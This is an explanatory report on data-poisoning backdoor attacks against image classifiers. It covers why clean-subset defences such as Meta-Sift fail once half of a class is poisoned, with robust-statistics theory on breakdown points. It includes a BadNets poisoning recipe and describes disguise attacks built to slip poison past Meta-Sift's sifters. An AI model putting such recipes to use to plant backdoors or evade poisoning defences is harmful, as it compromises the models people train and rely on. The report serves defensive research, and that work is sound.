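# Poisoning the majority of a training set, and why clean-subset defences assume that less than half of each class is poisoned

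## What is data poisoning, and what does it mean to recover a clean subset?

In data poisoning, an attacker changes some of a machine-learning model's training samples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model misbehaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, spam filters and malware detectors.

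Data poisoning is possible because hardly anyone reads the data that large models learn from. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how the attack usually happens. Developers need more data than people can check, so they automate the collection, and an outsider only has to put corrupted files on the web and wait for a crawler to pick them up. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CLIP, an image model that learned from 400 million image-text pairs gathered from the internet.

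Some defences against data poisoning try to find a clean part of a training set that may be poisoned, which is called clean-subset recovery. Many of these defences work only if less than half of the data is poisoned, and often this must hold within every class. An attacker who poisons more than half of a class breaks that per-class condition.

### How a poisoned sample changes a classifier

A classifier learns from samples that each pair an input, such as a small photograph, with a label naming its class. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit the labels, averaged over the whole training set. Each step computes the loss on the next handful of samples and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces it. The procedure doesn't check whether the labels are true, and Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent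 Backdoor Attacks*, point out that the samples a model currently gets wrong have the most influence on each step.

The running example here is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs that researchers have used as a test bed for years. It has ten classes, including dog, cat, horse and truck. Krizhevsky reports in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that it contains 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 separate test images, 1,000 per class.

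Suppose an attacker wants to be able to pass off any picture as a dog. The recipe comes from BadNets, an attack from 2017:

1. Take 2,500 training images that do not show dogs.
2. Put the same small red square in each of them.
3. Change their labels to "dog" and put them back.

The victim then trains as usual. A truck with a red square and the label "dog" is a hard sample, because its wheels and windows go with the label "truck" in thousands of other images. All 2,500 altered images contain the square, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to link the square to "dog". Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) illustrate the result in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* with a photograph of a horse. The trained model classifies the plain photograph correctly, but switches to "dog" once someone adds the red square.

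The planted behaviour is a backdoor, the square is its trigger, and dog is the target class. A source class is one from which the attacker takes samples to poison. The example has nine source classes, but there can be just one. In one test, Zeng and colleagues relabelled 1,000 cat images as dogs without adding a trigger. This poisoning planted no backdoor, but it lowered the model's accuracy on dogs from 93.5% to 83.8%.

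Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images, without a trigger, that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues count only images from other classes, since a dog with a red square that comes out as "dog" proves nothing:

attack success rate = Pr[ model(image + trigger) = dog, given that the true class is not dog ]

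The attacker wants both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high, because a model that fails on ordinary images will attract attention. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, ran BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. The attack success rate was above 95%, and clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.6% for a model trained on untouched data. But when Zeng and colleagues used the same attack at the same rate, their model's clean accuracy dropped from 95.3% to 84.0%, which an attentive developer ought to notice.

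This is a dirty-label attack because the poisoned images have false labels. False labels make the attack effective but also easier to detect, since a person who looks at the sample sees a truck labelled "dog". Turner and colleagues found some of the poisoned images using a classifier trained on only 1,024 images known to be clean. They ranked a 50,000-image training set, which included 100 poisoned images, by how poorly each image's label matched the classifier's predictions. The 300 worst matches included about 20 of the 100 poisoned images.

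A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only pictures that really are dogs, so their labels stay correct. Simply adding the trigger to these pictures mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues tried this on each class in turn, poisoning a quarter of the class raised the attack success rate above 50% for only one class. The model can already recognise a dog by its ears and snout, without relying on the trigger. They therefore perturbed each image just enough to make it hard for a model to classify, while a person would still call it a dog, and then added the trigger. This degrades the usual cues, so the model relies on the trigger instead.

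### Two ways to count the poison

The overall poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate this way, and most papers quote this figure. The per-class poison fraction is the share of samples with a given label that are poisoned.

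In the running example, the overall poisoning rate is 2,500 out of 50,000, or 5%. But all 2,500 poisoned images are now labelled "dog", alongside 5,000 clean dog images, so the poisoned fraction of the dog class is 2,500 / 7,500, or 33%. For the other nine classes it is zero. The overall rate matches the per-class rate in every class only when the attacker spreads the poison evenly over all the labels.

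A clean-label attack of the same size poisons a larger share of the class because it adds no images to it. Poisoning 2,500 real dogs leaves the overall rate at 5% but poisons half of the dog class. Zhao and Wressnegger used this setting for the clean-label attack in their tests. Attackers can often succeed with far fewer poisoned images. Zeng and colleagues poisoned 500 dogs, a tenth of the class and 1% of the training set, and the Turner attack still succeeded more than 99.9% of the time.

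### What a recovered subset is good for

A recovery method does not have to find every clean image. In the example, which has 47,500 clean images, a method that returned just 1,000 of them and no poisoned ones would already be useful, though how useful depends on what the defender does next.

One use of a recovered clean subset is as the base set for another defence, the small collection of known-good samples that many defences need. Zeng and colleagues sort these defences into four groups: those that look for poisoned samples in the training data, those that check whether a finished model contains a backdoor, those that remove the backdoor, and those that change the training procedure so that bad samples do less harm. Researchers usually tested such defences with a perfectly clean base set. Zeng and colleagues tested five of them with some poisoned samples in the base set.

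| Defence | What it does | Size of base set | Result with a clean base set | Poisoned samples slipped in | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency Detector | finds poisoned samples | 100 | finds 99.95% of the poison | 1 | finds 3.11% |
| MNTD | tells backdoored models from clean ones | 1,000 | detection score 99.9 (guessing gives 50) | 10 | 62.8 |
| I-BAU | removes backdoors | 1,000 | attack success 12.6% | 8 | 81.8% |
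| Neural Cleanse | finds and removes backdoors | 1,000 | attack success 18.8% | 30 | 62.7% |
| MW-Net | trains despite wrong labels | 100 | accuracy 91.2% | 20 | 81.8% |

The way backdoor removers work explains why a little poison in the base set does so much damage. I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both put a reconstructed trigger on some base-set images, keep the true labels, and train the model a little more, so that it unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. A poisoned image in the base set has the real trigger and the attacker's label, so training on it reinforces that link. Zeng and colleagues say I-BAU tolerates less contamination than Neural Cleanse because it puts the trigger on fewer images.

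They conclude that performance collapses when less than 1% of the base set is poisoned, but their own figures are more mixed. I-BAU failed with eight bad samples in a thousand, the Frequency Detector and MNTD failed at 1%, and Neural Cleanse failed at 3%. Accuracy was 70% with no defence, and MW-Net kept more than half of its advantage over that even when a fifth of its base set was mislabelled. Still, a base set that is 97% pure is not good enough for four of the five defences.

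The size requirement is much easier to meet. These defences ran on 100 or 1,000 samples, so a recovery method can discard tens of thousands of clean images that look faintly doubtful without weakening the defence that uses the rest.

The other possibility is to skip the second defence and train the final model on the recovered subset. Discarding too many images then makes that model less accurate. Zhao and Wressnegger measured this on CIFAR-10 under an attack called Blend, which mixes a faint trigger into the whole image. A model trained on a 30% selection of the data reached 90.9% accuracy, and one trained on 50% reached 94.7%, about the same as with the full clean dataset. Their finished method keeps roughly 55% of the data, and its average accuracy across eight attacks was 94.4%, the same as with no defence. Four years earlier, Zeng and colleagues could be confident of recovering only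 about 5% of a dataset across the settings they tried, which they said was too little to train a good model.

Purity still matters in a larger subset, because any poison left in it can plant the backdoor again when a model is trained on it. Zhao and Wressnegger's worst case was Adaptive Blend, a variant of Blend built to evade defences. About 0.5% of the selected data (some 150 images) was still poisoned, and the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with about 1% for most of the other attacks. That is a good result for a defence, but it means a method that recovers half of a dataset has to be nearly as strict as one that recovers a fiftieth, even about the borderline images that a smaller selection could leave out.

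### Why the defender has to assume something

Zeng and colleagues tested whether people can pick out clean images by eye. They hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave them sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a tenth of the images in each set poisoned. The inspectors missed about 11% of the dirty-label backdoor samples, which is already too many for a base set of 1,000 images, according to the table. They missed more than 86% of the samples with altered content and correct labels, compared with the 90% they would have missed by flagging a tenth of the images at random.

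A more basic problem is that an algorithm can't tell which pictures in the poisoned dog class are really of dogs. It will find two sorts of picture there, animals with snouts and assorted objects with a red square. A person knows which sort the word "dog" refers to, but the algorithm has only the labels to go by, and both sorts are labelled "dog". A few trusted photographs of dogs would solve this, but a defender who needs clean-subset recovery doesn't have any.

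Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without some assumption about the data or the attack, a backdoor cannot be told apart from an ordinary feature, and NIST repeats this conclusion in its guidance. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and left the labels correct. Models trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared. An ordinary feature can also work as a trigger when nobody has tampered with the training set. Earlier researchers had found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images of other classes makes a model more likely to answer "deer".

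Every defence of this kind relies on an assumption, stated or not. The assumption may be that poisoned samples form a separate cluster in the model's internal representation, that the trigger is small, or that learning the poison does not help a model with clean data. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. An attacker who knows which assumption a defender relies on can try to design around it, and someone has already done so for several of these.

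This report examines an assumption about numbers instead, that fewer than half of the samples labelled as each class are poisoned. The running example satisfies it, because clean dog images outnumber those with red squares by two to one. Meta-Sift, the recovery method that Zeng and colleagues built, depends on this assumption. The assumption is attractive partly because it requires no guess about what the trigger looks like, which makes it seem much safer than the others. But the defender has to justify it from knowledge of where the data came from and how much of it an attacker could have reached, because the images and labels alone cannot confirm it.

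## How does Meta-Sift use the assumption, and what happens when it fails?

Most defences that rely on a base set require it to be almost perfectly clean. Zeng and colleagues built Meta-Sift because no other method they tried could select a clean enough set of images.

Human inspectors couldn't select a clean enough subset. The inspectors who missed 11% of the dirty-label backdoor images also rejected 9% of the clean ones. Given 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, they would approve about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, so 1.3% of the approved set would be poisoned. Asking them for fewer images wouldn't lower that percentage, because they judge each image separately and answer only yes or no. If a method scores every image instead, the defender can take only the few with the best scores.

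Zeng and colleagues tried five existing scoring methods, and each did worse than random selection against at least one attack. One of the five reconstructs a typical picture of each class from a model trained on the poisoned data, then selects the images closest to that picture. They poisoned a tenth of the dog class in CIFAR-10 with Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack, and used this method to select 100 dog images. All 100 were poisoned, presumably because the reconstructed dog picture contained the trigger.

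### Splitting the data so that the two parts disagree

Meta-Sift relies on the fact that models do badly on data unlike the data they were trained on. A model that has seen only real dogs under the label "dog" does badly on trucks with red squares that have the same label, and vice versa. So if someone splits the training set in two, trains a model on one part and tests it on the other, the test loss should be highest when the split separates the clean images from the poisoned ones. Zeng and colleagues expect this to hold for every kind of poisoning, because an attacker always changes images, labels or both, which makes the poisoned data differ from the clean data.

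They turn the idea into an optimisation problem. Let D be the training set, with K classes. From the samples labelled as class k, choose a part B_k to train on, and let B be all these parts together. Then:

maximise over B: Σ L(θ(B), z), summed over the samples z outside B

where θ(B) minimises Σ L(θ, z), summed over the samples z inside B

subject to |B₁| = |B₂| = … = |B_K|

and |B₁| + |B₂| + … + |B_K| ≥ (1 − ε) · |D|

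L is the loss, θ denotes the model's parameters, and θ(B) denotes their values after training on B. The problem is bilevel because each candidate B at the outer level requires a complete training run at the inner level. The equality constraint makes every class contribute the same number of samples, so the base set is balanced.

The last line relies on the assumption that poisoned samples are fewer than clean ones. Zeng and colleagues call this a standard assumption in robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain accurate when some of the data are bad. They therefore set ε, the upper bound on the poisoned share of the dataset, to 0.5, so the training part must hold at least half of the data.

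### Only size separates the clean part from the poisoned part

The problem needs that last line to separate clean data from poisoned data, because the rest of it treats them alike. Suppose a clean-label attack poisons 2,000 of the 5,000 dog images and leaves 3,000 clean. Suppose also that a model trained on either group has the same average loss, h, on the other group. The other nine classes add little to the total either way, so we can ignore them.

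Training on the clean dogs and testing on the poisoned ones gives a total loss of 2,000h, while the reverse gives 3,000h. The goal is to maximise the total loss, so without the size condition the second split would be wrongly preferred, and the 2,000 poisoned dogs would be returned as the clean part. The size condition rules this out because it requires at least 2,500 images from each of the ten classes, and there are only 2,000 poisoned dogs.

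If instead 3,000 dog images are poisoned and 2,000 are clean, the size condition rules out the correct split and allows the wrong one. The two average losses won't be exactly equal in practice, but the formula uses no information about which images are genuine.

Taken literally, the condition can fail to protect a class even when less than half of it is poisoned. The quota of 2,500 comes from the size of the whole dataset, but a dirty-label attack makes its target class bigger. In the BadNets example, the dog class has grown to 7,500 images, and the third that are poisoned, 2,500 images with red squares, exactly fill the quota. A split that trains on the red-square images and tests on the 5,000 real dogs meets every condition, and if losses per image are comparable, its total loss is about twice that of the correct split. Meta-Sift still copes with this attack in the experiments, so the program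 evidently does something other than solve the problem as written.

### What the program does

Solving the problem exactly would mean training a model on every permissible B, and there are far too many ways to divide 50,000 images. Zeng and colleagues replace the yes-or-no choice with a weight v between 0 and 1 for each image:

maximise over the weights: Σ (1 − v_i) · L(θ(v), z_i)

where θ(v) minimises Σ v_i · L(θ, z_i)

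An image with a weight of 0.9 contributes nine tenths of its loss in training and one tenth in the test. Weights can change gradually, so the program can improve them in small steps, just as it trains a classifier. Because there are 50,000 weights to adjust, a small neural network with about 100 nodes produces them all. It calculates each image's weight only from the classifier's current loss on that image, so two images with the same loss get the same weight, regardless of what they show or how they are labelled.

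This version drops the conditions on size and balance. Zeng and colleagues say so, and rely on rules of thumb to have the same effect. All weights start close to one, and training stops before most of them have fallen, so most of the data stays on the training side. At the end, the program takes the same number of top-weighted images from each class.

They call a classifier together with its weight network a sifter. The whole procedure runs as follows:

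1. Warm up the classifier with one ordinary pass through the whole dataset, counting every image fully.
2. Take a small batch of images and work out what the classifier would become after one training step with the current weights.
3. Adjust the weight network so as to raise the weighted test loss of that provisional classifier. To save time, this calculation uses only some of the classifier's last layers, which small helper networks select.
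4. Take the real training step with the new weights and go on to the next batch. Stop after one pass through the data.
5. Repeat all of this from different random starts, to get several sifters. The default in Zeng and colleagues' published code is five.
6. Give each sifter its own copy of the dataset, with every image randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred, and let it produce a weight for each image. Average the weights and select the highest in each class.

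The larger group in each class gains its advantage during the warm-up. It supplies more of the images in every batch, so it has more influence on the classifier, and other things being equal, its loss falls first. The weight network then learns to give high-loss images low weights, so the classifier trains mostly on the group whose loss was already lower, and the gap widens. The program selects whatever the classifier learns first, which tends to be the majority. It therefore still relies on most of each class being clean, even though this is no longer an explicit condition.

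A group of images can be quick to learn because it is large or because the pattern its images share is simple. A red square in a fixed place, for example, is simpler than all the shapes a dog can take. Loss-Scan, one of the five older methods, uses the opposite rule to Meta-Sift and treats images with an unusually low loss early in training as suspicious.

The random cropping and blurring probably help with this. If cropping removes the red square from a poisoned picture of a truck, what remains is a truck labelled "dog", and the classifier's loss on it will jump. Zeng and colleagues measured how many images they could select before the first poisoned one, using CIFAR-10 with a 5% BadNets attack. With five sifters, they could select 5,170. When they left the images unaltered, they could select only 280, too few for the defences that need a base set of 1,000. The choice of alteration also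 matters, since only turning the images upside down gave 150. One sifter gave 1,550 and ten gave 5,330, so using more than five adds little.

Meta-Sift also needs tuning for each new dataset. In their notes on reusing the code, Zeng and colleagues advise stopping the warm-up while the classifier is still mediocre. For GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs, they suggest stopping at about 50% accuracy, whereas a fully trained model gets over 90%. To find good settings, they recommend adding a 10% Narcissus attack to the dataset and adjusting Meta-Sift until it selects none of the planted images.

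However, this procedure can't reveal that the assumption has failed, because it counts only the poison that the defender planted. If an attacker has already poisoned most of the dog class, settings that select the attacker's images and avoid the planted ones will look successful.

### Results while clean images are in the majority

Zeng and colleagues score a selection by its normalised corruption ratio (NCR), which is the share of poison among the selected images divided by the share that random selection would give. An NCR of 0% means the selection is clean, and 100% means it is no better than random selection.

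Meta-Sift had an NCR of 0% for 1,000-image base sets from CIFAR-10, in every run and against all twelve attacks tested. The result was the same on GTSRB, a collection of celebrity faces and three ten-class samples of ImageNet, excluding attacks that didn't work on those datasets. On CIFAR-10, each sifter took about 100 seconds, while the slowest of the older methods took about seven hours.

The selected images also worked as base sets. With them, I-BAU reduced attack success on GTSRB to 10.7% and Neural Cleanse reduced it to 16.4%, slightly better than the 12.6% and 18.8% that the same defences reached with randomly chosen clean images. Zeng and colleagues suspect that images which still score well after cropping and blurring are especially clear examples of their class.

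In all these experiments, well over half of each class was clean. The clean-label attacks poisoned 10% of one class. Relabelled cats made up 17% of the dog class, and dirty-label backdoors aimed at a single class made up 33% of it. Attacks spread over all classes poisoned 20% of each. Further tests on CIFAR-10 with less poison, down to 1% of a class, also gave an NCR of 0%.

Zeng and colleagues then raised the poison to 40% of the affected classes, and Meta-Sift still returned 1,000 clean images against all twelve attacks. At least on CIFAR-10 and with a base set of that size, an attacker who stays clearly below half of a class gains nothing against Meta-Sift by adding more poison.

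Meta-Sift is more likely to include poisoned images when it selects a larger subset. On GTSRB, which has about 39,000 images, it separated BadNets images from clean ones almost perfectly. It could select about 4,000 images before including poisoned ones when the attack swapped labels, and about 2,000 when the attack was Narcissus. Zeng and colleagues are confident of recovering 5% of a dataset whatever the attack, based on the Narcissus result.

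### Poisoning half of a class

In an appendix test headed "Poisoning the Majority", Zeng and colleagues reran the same twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 with half of the samples in each affected class poisoned. Their text describes the poison ratio as over 50%, but the results table lists exactly 50% for every attack, so poisoned images never outnumbered clean ones.

The last column below converts each NCR into poisoned images per 100 selected from an affected class. Random selection would include 50.

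| Attack | What the attacker changes | Classes affected | NCR (± standard deviation) | Poisoned images per 100 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label-flipping | labels | all ten | 23.6% ± 11.6 | 12 |
| Targeted label-flipping | labels | one | 35.2% ± 21.4 | 18 |
| Poison Frogs | images | one | 38.6% ± 16.2 | 19 |
| Blended | both | all ten | 43.7% ± 10.3 | 22 |
| Clean-Label | images | one | 46.1% ± 15.4 | 23 |
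| Blended | both | one | 46.4% ± 10.8 | 23 |
| BadNets | both | one | 53.6% ± 14.3 | 27 |
| Smooth | both | all ten | 53.6% ± 13.3 | 27 |
| Smooth | both | one | 54.2% ± 15.3 | 27 |
| BadNets | both | all ten | 56.3% ± 13.7 | 28 |
| Narcissus | images | one | 58.9% ± 20.1 | 29 |
| Input-aware backdoor | both | one | 63.1% ± 19.2 | 32 |

Meta-Sift failed against every attack. When the poison is in one class, a balanced base set of 1,000 images contains 100 from that class, so on average it would include between 18 and 32 poisoned images. That is enough to defeat I-BAU and MNTD and, in the worst case, Neural Cleanse. When the poison is in all ten classes, the base set would include between about 120 and 280 poisoned images, which is enough to defeat all three defences.

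Meta-Sift gives no warning when it fails. It ranks the images in each class and returns the number the user asked for, so a base set from a half-poisoned class looks the same as a good one. The base set goes abruptly from containing no poison when 40% of the class is poisoned to being useless at 50%. Zeng and colleagues tested nothing in between, so the failure could begin anywhere in that range.

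Still, Meta-Sift did better than chance against all twelve attacks. If only their number distinguished clean images from poisoned ones, Meta-Sift should do no better than chance on a half-poisoned class, with an average NCR near 100%. The actual averages run from 24% to 63%, so something besides their number must help Meta-Sift pick out clean images.

A likely explanation is that the clean images have more in common with one another. Zeng and colleagues remark that poisoned samples become more varied as an attacker adds more of them, and that it then becomes harder to reduce a model's loss on them. The best result in the table, for random label-flipping, fits this explanation. The images wrongly labelled "dog" come from nine different classes, so the real dogs are still by far the largest group of similar images. The results are worst for the input-aware backdoor and Narcissus, which both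 add a trigger that links the poisoned images to one class.

The paper has no results for a class that is 60% or 80% poisoned, so it is unknown how far past one half this advantage would last. Meta-Sift selects whatever the classifier learns first, so the NCR would probably rise past 100% at some point, making the base set dirtier than a random sample.

### Half of the dataset or half of each class?

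Zeng and colleagues state their assumption in two ways. In their problem setup, they assume that fewer than half of the samples in the dataset are poisoned. When they discuss attacks on Meta-Sift, they refer back to that passage but say that less than half of each class is poisoned.

The two assumptions are far from equivalent, and the table shows that Meta-Sift needs the one about each class. Eight of the twelve attacks affected only the dog class, and a clean-label attack such as Narcissus can poison half of that class by poisoning just 5% of the training set. Meta-Sift failed even though the poisoned share of the whole dataset was far below half. This was unavoidable because its final selection compares images only with others that have the same label, so clean trucks and horses can't make up for a shortage of clean dogs.

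Zeng and colleagues consider this attack impractical because few attackers could alter so much data. But their example is half of an entire web-scale dataset, and half of one class is much less data.

### Disguising the poison instead

An attacker who can't poison half of a class might try to make the images they do poison look clean to Meta-Sift. Zeng and colleagues tested two such attacks, assuming the attacker knows the method and has the whole training set. In one, the attacker adds faint noise to the poisoned images until a model trained on clean data has almost no loss on them. In the other, the attacker trains a set of sifters and adjusts the noise on the poisoned images until the sifters give them high weights.

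Both disguises worked on the models that the attacker had practised on. In the second version, the attacker's sifters selected only poisoned images from the target class. But when the defender trained new sifters on the altered data, they selected 1,000 clean images every time. A disguise fitted to one set of sifters evidently doesn't work on newly trained ones.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because the noise also made some of the attacks less effective. The success rate of Narcissus fell from 100% to below 10%, so Meta-Sift was keeping out poison that hardly worked any more. BadNets is the more convincing test because its success rate stayed at about 90%. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether someone could disguise the poison better.

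### Later tests by other researchers

Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* that Meta-Sift solves the easier problem, because it looks for clean samples rather than poisoned ones. They give the example of a dataset with 45,000 clean and 5,000 poisoned samples, where picking out a tenth of the clean samples is much easier than picking out a tenth of the poisoned ones because clean samples are so abundant. They also ran Meta-Sift on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets attack and asked it for increasing shares of the clean images. It was accurate for small shares but became less accurate when they asked for 80% or more.

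Pal and colleagues also point out that a defender who wants to use Meta-Sift to find all the poison has to know how much there is to decide where in the ranking to stop, though they acknowledge that Meta-Sift was never meant for this. Their argument also has a consequence they don't mention. If clean samples are easy to find because they are abundant, then poisoned samples are the easy ones to find in a class that is mostly poisoned.

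Computing time is a smaller concern. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *Secure Transfer Learning* that Meta-Sift took 489 seconds on the full CIFAR-10 training set. *Q-Detection* (2025), which proposes using quantum computers to help filter poisoned data, still treats Meta-Sift as the best existing method but criticises it because bilevel problems require heavy computation. Memory is more of a constraint than time, because Meta-Sift has to hold several sifters and several altered copies of the data.

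Zhang and colleagues also found a more serious weakness when they tested Meta-Sift on transfer learning, in which a developer downloads a large model trained by someone else and retrains only its last few layers on new data. This is common among people who can't afford to train a whole model. The researchers poisoned between 10% and 30% of the target class with seven attacks, on five image collections, and used Meta-Sift to select the cleanest 1% of each class.

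Meta-Sift let poisoned samples through even with simple attacks such as BadNets and Blended. It did worst on a noisy dataset of house-number photographs when the attacker had also planted the same backdoor in the downloaded model. The paper reporting these results proposes its own selection method, which also assumes that clean samples outnumber poisoned ones in every class. That method selected only clean samples in 212 of 225 tests.

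Zhang and colleagues don't analyse why Meta-Sift failed, but they show why several older detection methods fail under the same conditions. When only the last layers are trained, the model represents clean and poisoned images similarly, and the difference between their losses shrinks or disappears. Meta-Sift depends on that difference, so it probably fails for the same reason. At least 70% of the target class was clean in all of these tests, so a clean majority is not enough when the classifier can't learn to tell clean images from poisoned ones.

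## Why is one half the limit?

Meta-Sift failed once poison made up half of a class. Another algorithm might do better against the same attacks, but no algorithm that uses only the data can guarantee success at one half, because an attacker who controls half of a class can make the poison and the clean data interchangeable.

### Two explanations for the same data

Take all the samples that carry one label, such as "dog". Let P be the distribution of the clean ones, which describes how likely each possible picture is when nobody has interfered. Let Q be the distribution that the attacker chooses for the poison. If ε is the per-class poison fraction, the defender sees samples from the mixture

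M = (1 − ε) · P + ε · Q

Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls this Huber's contamination model. The defender can learn M as precisely as they like by collecting more samples, but they need to learn P.

At ε = 1/2 the mixture is M = ½P + ½Q, and swapping P and Q leaves it unchanged. The data therefore has the same distribution whether P is clean and Q is poison or the reverse. More samples don't help, because they only improve the estimate of M.

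Suppose that a single number describes each picture, and that ten pictures labelled "dog" have these numbers:

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15

The real dogs could be 1 to 5 or 11 to 15, with the attacker having added the rest. The defender receives the same list either way, so a program that picks the low group is right in one case and wrong in the other. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because a program that picks the low group with probability p is right with probability p in one case and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of those is at most one half.

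*Lecture 15* (Bahng and Zhang, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Sam Hopkins, uses this argument to prove that nobody can reliably estimate an average when half or more of the samples are corrupt. An attacker who controls more than half of the samples, such as six pictures out of ten, can make the fake group larger than the real one. A defender who trusts the larger group will then always choose the poison.

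### Why a clean majority helps

Now suppose the ten numbers are

1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 11, 12, 13, 14

and the defender knows that at least six of the pictures are clean. That isn't enough to find them, because there are 210 ways to choose six pictures from ten, and the real dogs could be 1, 2, 3, 11, 12 and 13. The defender also has to assume something about what clean data looks like, for instance that the numbers for real dogs differ by at most 5. Then only one set of six qualifies, the numbers from 1 to 6. In the evenly split list, a similar rule leaves two sets of five.

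If a defender assumes nothing about the clean distribution, even a 99% clean majority is not enough. For example, 99 of 100 values might be zero and the other a million. The true average is zero if an attacker planted the million, but 10,000 if it is a rare genuine value, and the defender cannot tell which. Bahng and Zhang also conclude that 1% corruption defeats such a defender.

Steinhardt (2018), in *Robust learning*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, develops a general condition on the clean data called resilience. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, define it as follows. A set S of points is (σ, η)-resilient around a centre μ if

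‖average(T) − μ‖ ≤ σ for every subset T of S with |T| ≥ (1 − η) · |S|

A set of points is resilient if deleting any share of them up to η, no matter which ones, leaves the average of the rest within σ of the centre. If the clean data is resilient, the defender can look for any resilient set as large as the clean set must be, and use its average.

This works because two large sets must overlap. Suppose 70 of 100 pictures are clean, and the defender finds some resilient set of 70. It shares at least 70 + 70 − 100 = 40 pictures with the clean set. Those 40 are a large part of both sets, so their average is within σ of both centres, and the two centres are at most 2σ apart. In general, the clean set has to be resilient to losing a share ε / (1 − ε) of its points, which here is 30/70. The guaranteed overlap shrinks quickly as the poison approaches one half:

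| Poisoned pictures out of 100 | Clean pictures | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap as a share of the clean set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 80 | 89% |
| 30 | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 49 | 51 | 2 | 4% |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

When half the points are poisoned, the defender can find a resilient set that shares no points with the clean set, and its average can be any distance from the clean set's average.

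However, the result guarantees only that the average is approximately right, whereas clean-subset recovery has to find clean samples. The 70 pictures that the defender finds may include all 30 poisoned ones, provided these don't move the average much. They would then be useless as a base set, since the backdoor remover I-BAU failed with eight bad samples in a thousand. Zeng and colleagues are right that a clean majority is a standard assumption in robust statistics, but the theorems that made it standard don't guarantee a clean subset, even when the assumption holds.

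### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure how much corruption an estimate can survive by its breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must corrupt to push the estimate as far as they like from the truth. The average and the median are at opposite extremes. Take the nine values from 1 to 9, whose average and median are both 5, and let an attacker replace the lowest ones with 1,000:

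| Values replaced | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 116 | 6 |
| 4 | 448 | 9 |
| 5 | 559 | 1,000 |

A single bad value can move the average by any amount. Loh shows that in the contamination model, where a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, if the clean average is zero then the contaminated average is ε times the poison's average, which the attacker can make as large as they like. The median of nine values, by contrast, stays within the range of the original values until the attacker controls five of them.

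The University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025), from a course on robust machine learning, includes a formula for how far an attacker can move the median when the clean data follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Given enough samples, the error is at most about t · σ, where t solves

Φ(t) = 1/2 + ε

and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t. With 10% poison the error is at most about 0.25σ, with 30% it is 0.84σ, with 40% it is 1.28σ and with 49% it is 2.33σ. At 50% the equation has no solution, because Φ(t) never reaches 1. The swap argument rules out any estimate with a higher breakdown point than the median's, apart from useless ones that ignore the data.

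### A short list instead of one answer

In the list of ten evenly split numbers, the defender can't tell which group is clean but can still narrow the answer down to two groups. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this idea when only a fraction α of the data is clean and α may be well below one half. It uses list-decodable learning, which Balcan and co-authors introduced in 2008. A problem is (m, δ) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which has an error of at most δ.

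Suppose the defender has 1,000 pictures labelled "dog", of which only 300 are clean, so α = 0.3. The attacker's 700 pictures are enough for two convincing imitations of a clean class, with 300 pictures each, but the remaining 100 are too few for a third. The defender then sees three equally plausible groups and needs a list of three answers. In general, each candidate must account for a fraction α of the data, and candidates that are far apart can't share samples, so there can be only about 1/α of them.

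Charikar and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for a broad class of problems. Their list has at most

m ≤ ⌊1 / ((1 − s) · α)⌋

entries, where s is a slack parameter that the defender sets to at most one half. With α = 0.3 and s = 0.1, this gives ⌊1/0.27⌋ = 3. Reducing the slack can shorten the list but weakens the guarantee on the error.

When the task is to estimate an average, the clean data must have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, but the poison can be anything at all. Then, with high probability, one of the candidates is within

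O( σ · √( log(2/α) / α ) )

of the true average. For α = 0.3 the expression inside the brackets is about 2.5σ, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves open. That compares well with a single clean sample. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each varied independently with standard deviation σ, a typical image would be about 55σ from the average. Once α reaches 0.51, the list needs only one entry.

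The algorithm first gives each data point its own estimate of the answer and confines all the estimates to a small ellipse. Poison can then influence the estimates for clean points only by changing the shape of the ellipse, and points that change it a lot show up as outliers, which the algorithm removes. It then groups the remaining estimates into clusters and returns one candidate for each. Charikar and colleagues' intuition is that poison resembling the clean data can't shift the answer much, while poison different enough to shift it ends up in a cluster of its own.

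A clean-label backdoor uses the first kind, and a backdoor can work without noticeably shifting any average. The theorem also requires a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks don't have. Even for a simple linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues admit that their bound guarantees essentially nothing, because a model that ignores its input already meets it.

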